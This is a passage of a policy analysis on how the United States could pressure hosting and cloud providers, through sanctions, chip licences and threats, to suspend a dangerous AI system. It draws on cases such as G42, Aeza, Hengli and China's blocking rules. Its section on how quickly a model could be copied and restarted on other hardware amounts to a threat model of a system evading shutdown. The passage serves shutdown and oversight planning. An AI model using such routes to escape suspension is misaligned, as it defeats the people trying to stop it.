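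Pressure on the host's suppliers is more promising. After the Dutch press tied the network to attacks on Danish government bodies, the supplier MIRhosting said it had paused services to the host, WorkTitans, while it investigated. A network supplier with respectable customers has more to lose than the host it serves. But cutting the connection would only isolate an AI system without shutting it down, and a supplier inside a non-cooperating state would be harder to persuade.

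### How easily an AI system could move

Hackers' websites and tools fit on part of an ordinary server, and their owner can set them up elsewhere in hours. A large AI system needs scarce chips, fast connections between them and a lot of electricity, so an operator who loses one host may not find another. This is a fair objection to treating bulletproof hosting as a model for AI, but it is weaker for systems that need fewer chips.

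Copying the model rarely stops an operator from moving to another host. The largest Llama 3 model is 810 gigabytes and would take about 1.8 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model ten times larger would take about 18 hours. The operator could also have left a copy with a second host beforehand.

The table gives rough estimates of how much hardware each kind of work needs, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and how soon the work could restart elsewhere. The smaller figures apply if the operator compresses the model, which usually lowers its quality slightly.

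| Work | Hardware | Time to restart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Website or hacking tool | Part of one ordinary server | Hours |
| AI model with 70 billion parameters | 1 or 2 chips | Hours |
| AI model with 405 billion parameters | 8 to 16 chips | About a day, if a server is free |
| AI model ten times larger | 80 to 160 chips | Days, if a small cluster is free |
| Thousands of copies of a large model | Many thousands of chips | Weeks to months |
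| Training run on the scale of Llama 3 | 16,384 chips and over 20 megawatts | Months or longer |

The objection therefore applies to training runs and to systems that are dangerous only when many copies are running, but not to a single copy that needs up to about 160 chips, or 20 servers. Twenty servers draw around 200 kilowatts, which a modest commercial data centre can supply, and they would stay far below the limit in the American remote-access rule.

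Even heavily sanctioned countries have this much hardware. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. At eight chips a server, that is nearly 8,900 chips, enough for 55 copies of the model that needs 160. Most of those chips probably have users already, but a government that wanted to protect a dangerous system could order a user to free some up, and a private operator could outbid a current user.

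Scarce hardware is also less reassuring in Case B than it might seem. A small hosting firm couldn't run a system that needs ten thousand chips, so a dangerous system that fits on its machines will probably fit on someone else's.

### G42's choice

G42 had much more to lose than Aeza. The Abu Dhabi company builds data centres and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and American officials worried that China could obtain advanced American technology through it.

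| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raises G42's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The New York Times |
| December 2023 | G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, tells the Financial Times that the company is phasing out Chinese hardware |
| January 2024 | The chairman of a congressional committee on China asks the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List |
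| February 2024 | G42 says it has sold its Chinese investments |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department lets G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips |

Xiao gave a commercial reason, saying that G42 needed American partners and could not work with both sides. The US government also had a strong threat available, because since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates, and it could refuse to grant one. It succeeded without imposing sanctions on G42, so a count of sanctions would leave out one of the clearest successes of American economic pressure on an AI company.

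In return, Microsoft invested in G42 and gave it closer access to Microsoft's cloud technology, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that they had worked out with both governments. American chips came more slowly. Microsoft imported some for its own data centres in the Emirates, but G42 did not get permission to make a large purchase of its own until 29 months after Sullivan's first approach.

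The sale of the Chinese shares shows how verification could fail. Press reports later said that G42's Chinese holdings had passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. G42 no longer held the shares, as Washington had wanted, but Sheikh Tahnoon still had influence over them. Similarly, an AI system could keep running after its host truthfully reported dropping it, if the operator's account had moved to another company with the same chairman.

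G42 took about six months to announce the change and ten to complete the deal with Microsoft. A suspension could be much quicker because it wouldn't require rebuilding networks or selling shares, as G42 had to do. The Emirati government was involved in the decision from the beginning, since Sheikh Tahnoon, the official Sullivan approached, also chaired the company. In Case C, a phone call to someone in that position might get the machines switched off the same day. If he refused, the owner would have little freedom to overrule him.

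### Conditions on Gulf chip exports

American licences now give Washington continuing leverage over the largest data centres in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres, and the Emirates promised to do more to prevent the diversion of American technology. In September, the department licensed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the Emirates under updated safeguards.

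G42's November 2025 licence came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Humain, a Saudi company, received the same allowance on the same terms. The November 2026 rule still requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to the Emirates.

The published conditions deal mainly with who may obtain or use the chips. None is known to require a data centre to suspend an AI system at the US government's request. American officials could add such a duty to future licences, along with requirements to name the person responsible for responding to these requests and to hold regular drills, much as Miotti proposes for states that join a treaty. An owner who refused to suspend a system would lose the next shipment of chips. That penalty would matter much less to owners who already have all the chips they want than to those who are still building.

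The US government has a more direct route when an American company operates the data centre. If Microsoft runs the machines, the government can order it to suspend the AI system, whoever owns the land. The Emirati authorities could still send people into the building to prevent this, but they would be defying the country they expect to supply their future chips.

### Size, dependence and the local government

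A firm's size predicts these outcomes poorly. G42, by far the largest of the firms, gave in to pressure without being sanctioned, while Aeza kept operating after it was sanctioned and its leaders were arrested. Elaf, the Iraqi bank, was small but gave in at once because it wanted its dollar accounts back.

A firm's dependence on American goods or dollars and the attitude of the government where its servers are both explain the results better. The two are hard to separate, because G42 had strong reasons to comply and a government that agreed, while Aeza had neither. The Dutch seizures help a little to separate them, because WorkTitans seems to have needed nothing from Washington, but its servers were in a country willing to seize them. Megaspeed's servers are similarly exposed because Malaysia chose to support the American listing.

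None of these firms faced the situation in Case A, where a firm depends heavily on the United States and its own government orders it to keep a customer's machines running.

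## When the home government forbids compliance

Suppose Washington tells the provider in Case A to suspend the AI system, and Beijing tells it to keep the system running. The provider will break one government's rules either way, so it has to work out which government can hurt it more.

### The firm's calculation

In the model introduced earlier, a firm that cares only about money complies if (*p* − *r*) × *L* > *D*. The left side is what the American threat is worth to the firm, and *D* is the cost of complying. When the home government forbids compliance, that cost has two parts:

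*D* = *C* + *q* × *H*

*C* is the business the provider loses by dropping its customer, *q* is the chance that its own government punishes it, and *H* is the harm the punishment would do to the provider. The government could fine the provider, let others sue it, arrest its managers or seize the data centre.

The numbers in this table are invented. The American threat is worth $2.5 billion, as in the earlier example, and only Beijing's threat changes.

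| | Fines and lawsuits | Arrest of managers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customer (*C*) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Chance of punishment (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of punishment (*H*) | $0.4 billion | $5 billion |
| Total cost of suspending (*D*) | $0.7 billion | $3 billion |
| Value of the American threat | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Suspend | Keep running |

The $5 billion is a guess at how much of the company's money its managers would give up to stay out of prison. The true figure could be far higher, because they would be using shareholders' money to avoid a sentence they would serve themselves. With these numbers, the threat of arrest changes the managers' decision if they think the chance of arrest is above 40 per cent.

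Washington could get the provider to comply again by raising the threatened loss, *L*, from $5 billion to more than $6 billion. It can also threaten managers with prosecution, but this only works on those who travel to countries that might extradite them.

### Europe's blocking statute

The European Union passed its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement, the European Commission added the restored Iran sanctions to the statute's list of American laws. The change took effect on 7 August 2018, the day the first of those sanctions returned.

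The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the listed laws and bars European courts from enforcing American judgments based on them. A company that suffers losses because someone applied those laws can sue for damages. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm its interests or the EU's.

Each member state sets its own penalties, and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000. A fine of that size would hardly have affected Total's decision to leave Iran, given how much it had at stake in the United States. A company could also say it was leaving for commercial reasons, which officials would have struggled to disprove. In the model, both *q* and *H* were therefore close to zero.

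France, Germany and Britain also tried to give companies a way to be paid. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would match payments so that no money had to cross Iran's border. For example, a French firm might sell €100,000 of medicine to a hospital in Tehran while a German firm bought €100,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. The German firm would pay the French one through INSTEX, and the hospital would pay the grower through a sister institution in Iran.

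INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, before its shareholders, by then ten European states, decided to close it in March 2023. It needed roughly equal trade in both directions, which was hard to find once Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil. More importantly, INSTEX avoided American banks but did not protect its users from secondary sanctions, so a company could still lose its American customers for using it.

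#### Bank Melli and its phone lines

One European dispute closely resembles a hosting firm's problem. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state bank. OFAC put the bank back on the SDN List on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom Deutschland gave notice ending the contracts immediately. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

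A Hamburg court made Telekom keep the lines working until the ordinary notice periods ran out. The bank appealed, and the appeal court referred questions about the blocking statute to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had told Telekom to act. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination. Before doing so, the court must weigh the losses the company would face and whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not done.

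The ruling came three years after most large firms had left Iran, so it can't explain why they left. It does show that a court can order an infrastructure firm to keep serving a customer the United States has listed, unless the firm can show that it has a different reason to stop or that continuing would cause it a disproportionate loss.

### China's counter-sanctions laws

China copied parts of the European approach and added stronger penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the main instruments.

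| Instrument | Date | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | September 2020 | The commerce ministry can restrict trade, investment and travel by foreign firms that cut off Chinese companies without a commercial reason |
| Blocking Rules | January 2021 | The ministry can forbid compliance with foreign measures that unfairly stop Chinese companies trading with third countries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | The government can retaliate, and Chinese parties can sue anyone who harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions |
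| Supply-chain regulation (Order 834) | April 2026 | Authorities can punish unlawful collection of supply-chain information in China and retaliate against threats to supply chains |
| Extraterritorial jurisdiction regulation (Order 835) | April 2026 | The government can block many other foreign measures that it considers improper, blacklist foreigners who promote them and make surprise inspections |

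Under China's Blocking Rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) explains, a Chinese company has 30 days to tell the commerce ministry that a foreign measure is stopping its normal business with a third country. If officials from several departments decide that the measure is an unjustified use of foreign law, the ministry can issue a blocking order. A company that can't safely obey the order can ask for an exemption, which the ministry normally decides on within 30 days, or sooner in an urgent case. Anyone who loses money because another company followed the blocked sanctions can sue that company in China.

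The ministry first used these powers on 2 May 2026, when it ordered that American sanctions on five refiners accused of buying Iranian oil "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed". The order came eight days after OFAC listed Hengli, the largest of the five, but more than a year after it listed the first.

Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) says the order binds Chinese companies, foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, and foreigners in China. Offenders risk warnings, fines, and restrictions on doing business in China or on entering or leaving the country. The travel restrictions would worry a foreign bank's local manager more than a fine. Morrison Foerster notes that the Blocking Rules don't specify a maximum fine.

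Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) argues that the order mainly targets secondary sanctions and seems not to affect the primary sanctions that bind Americans and dollar payments through New York. The law firm therefore expects international banks to be more likely than other companies to keep obeying Washington. Zhao Deming, a lawyer at China's Global Law Office, writes in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) that a company wouldn't break the order by ending a contract that sanctions have made impossible to perform normally, but might break it by refusing a deal it could still have carried out. That distinction gives a cautious bank considerable room to refuse deals, since the bank will often be the one explaining whether it could have carried them out.

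### What happened to Hengli

Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) runs a refinery and chemical complex in north-eastern China that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. OFAC put the company on the SDN List on 24 April 2026 and accused it of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. The Treasury said tankers it had already sanctioned had delivered more than five million barrels to the refinery. Hengli's Shanghai-listed parent company denied ever doing business with Iran.

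OFAC allowed until 24 May to wind down some transactions with Hengli, but any money owed to the company had to go into a blocked American account, according to Stephenson Harwood. At least two Asian customers for its petrochemicals rushed to cancel orders, people familiar with the deals told Bloomberg (*US sanctions on China oil giant turn up heat on teapot refiners*, The Straits Times). The parent company's shares fell 10 per cent on Monday 27 April, the daily limit in Shanghai.

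Hengli said it had enough crude for more than three months and would pay for its oil in yuan. Press reports differ on whether paying in yuan was a change. Bloomberg reported that the company would do so in future, while a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times said it would continue to.

#### The Singapore unit

The refinery also owned a trading company in Singapore, so OFAC's ownership rule blocked that company too. Yap, Chen and colleagues reported in *Chinese Government entity takes over sanctioned refiner's trading unit* that within days the refinery had cut its stake from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. A company owned by a local Chinese government body took the other 95 per cent.

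On paper this took the unit outside the sanctions, but two Western shipbrokers and two derivatives brokers told Reuters they still couldn't do business with it. On 11 May, nine days after Beijing's blocking order, industry sources said the unit planned to close (AsiaOne, *Hengli Petrochemical's former Singapore unit to cease operations, sources say*). It had about 100 employees and, according to The Business Times' *Hengli’s ex-Singapore unit dismisses staff after US sanctions*, had sourced raw materials for Hengli's plants in China.

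Another Chinese-owned business in Singapore, the inspection company CCIC Singapore, met the same outcome more slowly. The United States sanctioned it in May 2025 for allegedly checking Iranian oil cargoes. A Singapore court ordered it to be wound up in October 2026 at the request of a related company in Hong Kong, according to Ship & Bunker's *Inspection Company CCIC Singapore Ordered to Wind Up* (2026).

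Beijing's orders have much more force over companies and people inside China than over those abroad. Beijing could change who owned Hengli's Singapore unit, but it couldn't make a broker in another country do business with the unit.

#### A change of supplier

By June, Hengli was doing roughly what Washington wanted. Traders quoted in Channel Africa's *China’s Hengli seeks West African, Middle Eastern oil after sanctions* said it had bought at least two million barrels of West African crude and was trying to buy only oil that wasn't under sanctions. S&P Global reported that it had stopped buying Iranian crude. According to both the traders and S&P Global's *Chinese independent refineries return to crude market as prices fall* (2026), Hengli was making the new purchases to get off the American sanctions list.

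This is some of the best evidence that a Chinese company will yield to Washington after Beijing has told companies to ignore the sanctions. But the change took weeks, and it was becoming easier to make because the American blockade had cut Iran's exports and the price of ordinary Middle Eastern crude fell from $92.8 a barrel on 2 June to $66.3 on 1 July. Hengli also didn't obviously disobey Beijing, since the blocking order prohibited companies from following sanctions on Hengli but didn't specify where Hengli should buy oil.

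It is also hard to confirm that Hengli stopped buying Iranian oil, since the company says it never bought any. In August, the Hindustan Times still described Hengli as funding Iran's government in the headline *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026).

Hengli hadn't collapsed by the autumn. Its parent company made a net profit of 10.3 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, up 104 per cent on a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *恒力石化：前三季度净利润102.56亿元，同比增长104.2%* (2026). Third-quarter profit rose 55 per cent, although revenue fell slightly.

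These profits don't show that the sanctions were harmless. Feng reports in *Sinopec's three-quarter profit surges 25.3pc on rising oil prices* that the state refiner Sinopec's third-quarter profit rose by 64 per cent, so the whole industry was having a good quarter. 中财网's *恒力石化Q3利润大增54% 成本传导超预期炼化再定价启动* (2026) adds that Hengli had cut its volumes and that its taxes and surcharges fell by 3.4 billion yuan, more than its profit for the quarter. Still, Hengli was operating at a profit six months after OFAC sanctioned it. Trump said after visiting Beijing in May that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refiners, but OFAC is not known to have lifted those on Hengli.

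### The reported pause in lending

On 7 May, five days after the blocking order, Bloomberg reported advice from China's financial regulator that seemed to contradict it. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reports that the regulator had advised the country's largest banks to temporarily suspend new yuan loans to the same five refiners, and asked them to review their existing business with the companies while they waited for further guidance.

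Bloomberg's report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it. The regulator reportedly gave this advice before the commerce ministry issued its order. Officials may have wanted the banks to wait until the government had settled its policy, and the order may then have replaced the advice. The report is therefore weak evidence that Beijing secretly told banks to break its own order, and somewhat better evidence that Beijing's first concern when the sanctions arrived was to protect its largest banks.

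Other reporting suggests that the order didn't solve the refiners' financial problems. S&P Global (2026) reported on 4 May that finance was still a bottleneck, and that other independent refiners were setting up new companies and separate bank accounts in case Washington listed them next. They would have had less reason to do this if they had trusted the order to protect them.

If Beijing does combine public defiance with private caution, a firm can't tell from a published order how likely punishment is. In the model, it might put *q* at 80 per cent after reading the order, then at 5 per cent after a call from the regulator. The firm's managers might know the real figure, but officials in Washington probably wouldn't. Those officials could drop a threat that was about to work, or penalise a firm that was quietly complying.

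Beijing also chooses when to do more than protest. In November 2026, the State Department sanctioned two Chinese companies over dealings with Cuba. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026), the commerce ministry condemned the move and reserved the right to act, but it announced no blocking order.

### Suing the banks that obeyed

Private lawsuits can also make complying more expensive. Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two American banks in July 2023 to buy oil from a company in Hong Kong, but the payments never arrived. In February 2024, OFAC listed the Hong Kong company as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and in May the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or "released" it to OFAC.

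Haiyue itself was not under sanctions. In February and March 2026, it sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest, according to Morrison Foerster. Haiyue argues that the banks helped carry out discriminatory measures against a Chinese company. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending in July.

American law required the banks to freeze the money. Haiyue's lawyers sued the Chinese subsidiaries because a Chinese court can reach their staff, licences and assets. If Haiyue wins, every foreign bank with a branch in China will have to treat such claims as a cost of obeying OFAC. But $40 million is small compared with losing a bank's American business, so damages on that scale wouldn't change many decisions.

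A company caught between two governments' laws can sometimes resolve the conflict by asking the sanctioning government for a licence. Stephenson Harwood describes a 2024 case in which a Chinese company reportedly sued a European one that had stopped a payment because of American sanctions. The dispute ended when the European company got a licence from OFAC and paid. In an AI emergency, the US government would have no reason to license the dangerous system, but it could license the provider's foreign suppliers to keep serving everyone else. The suppliers would then have less reason to break their Chinese contracts.

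### What differs for an AI system

China's blocking order couldn't stop Hengli from losing foreign customers, because they were outside its reach. An AI system in a Chinese data centre can run without foreign customers, so Beijing can protect it much more effectively than it could protect Hengli's foreign trade.

The Blocking Rules would be an awkward tool for forbidding compliance because they deal with foreign measures that interfere with trade between China and third countries, and the AI system's operator might well be a Chinese company renting machines from another Chinese company. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Order 835 fit better. In practice, an official could phone the provider and tell it to leave the machines on, and the provider would be unlikely to ask which law he was using.

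Beijing has also begun to prepare countermeasures in disputes over AI. On 19 October 2026, Washington sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of Google's AI secrets. A week later, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it ban foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if they had stolen Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) links the proposal to the fact that Beijing increasingly views technology as a strategic asset. The following month, BIS added Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to the Entity List, in the list's first additions since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Beijing is not known to have issued a blocking order for Apex.

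#### If the state wants the system to run

A government that values the system can send police and engineers into the data centre, take over the accounts and restart the computing jobs without the provider's consent. This might take hours if the provider's staff cooperate and days if they don't. The provider could make a restart harder by wiping the stored files, but its managers would then be much more likely to go to prison, and the operator might have another copy.

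Seizure also weakens Washington's threat. If a provider suspends the system and its government then seizes the data centre and restarts it, Washington might not believe that the seizure was genuine, and might impose the penalties anyway. In the example above, the threat was worth $2.5 billion because complying cut the provider's chance of being punished from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. If the provider expects a 60 per cent chance of punishment even after complying, the threat is worth only $1 billion. To prevent this, Washington would have to promise in advance not to punish a provider whose government has taken its machines.

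Beijing could also forbid the provider to prove that it had complied. In May 2026 it used Order 835 for the first time, to block an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The justice ministry forbade anyone to help the investigators, who had reportedly asked Chinese banks for extensive records. A similar order could forbid a cloud provider to send American officials the logs showing that it had turned the system off.

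#### If the state privately wants it stopped

A government may publicly refuse a foreign demand to suspend an AI system and still fear the system itself. An AI that attacks American hospitals could later attack Chinese ones, so the Chinese government might want the provider to stop it, as long as China did not appear to be giving in to American pressure.

To suspend the system, the provider would need a reason unrelated to sanctions. It could say that the operator had broken its terms of service, or that the machines needed urgent repairs. European companies could leave Iran in much the same way, because the EU's blocking statute didn't stop them from leaving for commercial reasons. Beijing could also quietly exempt the provider.

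Washington could make it easier for Beijing to tolerate compliance by delivering its threat in private and letting Beijing present the suspension as its own decision. A public ultimatum would make the American penalties more believable, but it would also make the provider's compliance harder for Beijing to ignore. As a compromise, Washington could show its prepared sanctions to both Chinese officials and the provider, and publish nothing until the deadline passes. Beijing would then have three days to let the provider comply without having to admit anything.

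## Retaliation and the sanctioning state's restraint

A provider threatened with American sanctions has to guess whether Washington would impose them. The strongest measures, such as cutting China's largest banks off from dollars, would also hurt the United States and its allies, and China could retaliate. The two governments tested each other's resolve repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, mainly over chips, minerals and Iranian oil.

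### The affiliates rule

BIS wrote its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or through other companies.

Suppose two listed companies own 30 per cent and 20 per cent of an unlisted company in Shenzhen that leases servers. Neither controls it alone, but their stakes add up to 50 per cent, so a supplier would need the same licences to sell to it as to its listed owners. If the smaller stake were 19 per cent, the rule wouldn't automatically apply.

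Mondaq (2026) explains that the strictest owner's restrictions apply to the whole company, even if that owner has the smaller stake. If Huawei held the 20 per cent, the foreign direct product rule would apply to the leasing company, and a Taiwanese factory would need an American licence to sell it even a cheap Wi-Fi chip. But the test is ownership rather than control, and National Law Review notes that a listed company could choose an affiliate's directors without bringing it under the rule, provided that listed parties owned less than half of it.

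The rule would be useful against the large cloud provider in Case A, because without it BIS has to find and name each subsidiary through which the provider might buy chips. But BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect, in exchange for Chinese minerals.

### Chips for minerals

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
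| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates rule takes effect | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Adds more rare earths, and some foreign goods made with Chinese materials or technology |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban for about a year |
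| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Issues the remote-access rule | Threatens countermeasures |
| 24 November 2026 | | Extends its suspension of the December 2024 ban to 27 January 2027 |

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the 2025 suspensions in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China's October controls came ten days after the affiliates rule, but Beijing had other grievances, so the rule may not have been their only cause.

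Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in some chips, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). According to the article, Beijing's controls helped make Washington back down in 2025. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the return of those controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

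The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could bring the affiliates rule back quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on the same exemption from public comment that lets officials impose new controls at once. The obstacle is that China would probably restore its own controls in response. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS gave no substantive reason for the latest extension. The new deadline does, however, match the end of the truce.

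Beijing has been cautious too. On 17 November 2026, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, and on 23 November BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Beijing still extended its pause on the mineral ban the next day. Washington can evidently tighten some controls on Chinese AI without losing access to the minerals, at least for a few weeks.

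China still forbids exports of these minerals to American military users, as the China specialist Bonnie Glaser explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The truce remains fragile. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. By early December, neither government was known to have ended its suspension, and Xi was due to meet Trump again that month in Miami.

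### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker, shows how quickly China can put pressure on a third country. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too.

On 30 September 2025, the day after that rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself power to block decisions at Nexperia. He feared that its chief executive was improperly moving production capacity to his own foreign company. Four days later, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components, according to Morrison Foerster.

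Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent most of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut carmakers off from parts they could not quickly replace. Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico in late October, a little over three weeks after the ban. China began exempting chips for civilian use in early November, after the Busan truce. On 19 November, the Dutch minister suspended his order, citing progress in talks with Beijing.

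China didn't get everything it wanted. A Dutch court had separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Those measures stayed in force after the minister's order ended, and in May 2026 Wingtech was still suing in China for control and about $1.2 billion in damages.

The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's head office, but China controlled the factories that finished its chips. An ally that joined American sanctions on a Chinese cloud provider could face similar pressure from China. The Netherlands would be an obvious target, because Washington relies on it to control ASML's exports.

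### The threat to Iran's trading partners

On 24 August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced "Operation Economic Outcast", a campaign to cut Iran off from the world economy. He threatened secondary sanctions on foreign companies and banks that kept doing business with Iran. Countries would get a "cure period" to stop, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon*. But Bessent didn't say when China's cure period would end, and the first round of sanctions named no large Chinese bank.

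WXXI News reports that when reporters asked why the penalties weren't immediate, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" He was defending a decision to warn banks first, and he insisted that nobody was beyond the reach of American sanctions. Still, a bank could reasonably conclude that being larger made it safer from them.

Trump had previously threatened secondary sanctions on any country or company that bought Iranian oil. OFAC had sanctioned several Chinese refiners, including Hengli, but not every buyer, and none of China's largest banks. NDTV's *US' Iran D-Day Threat Hinges On Willingness To Hit China* is therefore slightly unfair in saying that he never followed through. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told NDTV that Bessent's caution made sense before a summit but risked confirming Beijing's view that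 Washington was reluctant to punish major Chinese companies.

The banks that Washington has acted against since then are much easier targets.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The UAE operations of Egypt's Banque Misr | Proposed ban on US correspondent accounts |
| 4 September | Golden Global, a small Turkish investment bank | SDN listing |
| September | VTB, a Russian state bank | Designation over its dealings with Iran |
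| 15 October | International Development Bank, in Iraq | SDN listing, with a licence for winding down business |
| 15 October | Banco Internacional de Comercio, in Cuba | Designation by the State Department |

Golden Global was Turkey's 35th-largest bank, with about $517 million in assets, according to CNBC's *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank accused of enabling Iran* (2026). VTB is far larger, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*, but the United States had already frozen its assets in 2022 over Ukraine. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) lists two Iranian offshore banks among the other targets in October.

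On 23 November, OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals. The companies included at least eight in Dubai and one in Hong Kong, according to The Times of Israel's *US sanctions dozens of alleged Iranian ‘shadow banking’ networks*. OFAC is not known to have sanctioned any large Chinese bank by early December.

Lack of evidence might explain part of this. *US Treasury adds Iran-linked individual, Hong Kong-based company to sanctions list* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the Treasury estimated Banque Misr's UAE operations had handled $1.8 billion for companies possibly linked to Iran's shadow banks. The Treasury also traced $2.6 billion in suspect payments to the Emirates through banks in China, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities*. That money may have passed through many banks that didn't know its source. Suspect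 payments also went through banks in Britain and Singapore, and the Treasury isn't known to have sanctioned those banks either.

Fear of retaliation is probably a larger part of the explanation. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told NDTV that Beijing would see sanctions on a Chinese bank as a breach of the truce and might restrict exports of minerals or medicines. The Maritime Executive quotes Jim Mullinax, a former American sanctions official, who expects China's response to depend on the bank's size. Some experts had expected Washington to hold back until Trump met Xi in September. The two men met again in November and were due to meet in December, so Washington still had a reason to hold back.

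### Why a bigger threat can be weaker

The earlier model, in which a threat is worth (*p* − *r*) × *L* to the provider, shows how an enormous threat can be worth less than a moderate one. These numbers are invented:

| | Sanctions on the provider | Sanctions on its largest banks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the provider (*L*) | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance if it refuses (*p*) | 80% | 10% |
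| Chance if it complies (*r*) | 30% | 0% |
| Value of the threat | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |

The second penalty is four times as severe, but the provider doubts that Washington would impose it.

The provider has good reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threat. Washington hopes the threat will make sanctions unnecessary. If the provider lets the deadline pass, cutting off a large Chinese bank would immediately damage both economies and might still not stop the machines running the AI system. Washington's best reason to go ahead would be to make its next threat believable, and a president might not think that was worth a financial crisis.

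If Washington bluffs over the banks and then backs down, a provider may also wonder whether the sanctions it faces are real. Officials would do better to threaten only what the president has already agreed to do. They could also build up mineral stocks and promise help to allies beforehand, which would make retaliation easier to bear.

### Would an AI emergency be different?

A danger to everyone might make leaders accept economic damage that they would not accept to stop Iran's oil trade. Washington has tolerated that trade for decades and can do so for another month. If an AI system were shutting down American hospitals, people would be dying and voters would expect the president to act. In early 2020, governments closed much of their own economies to slow COVID-19. Two years later, the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine, despite their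 dependence on Russian energy.

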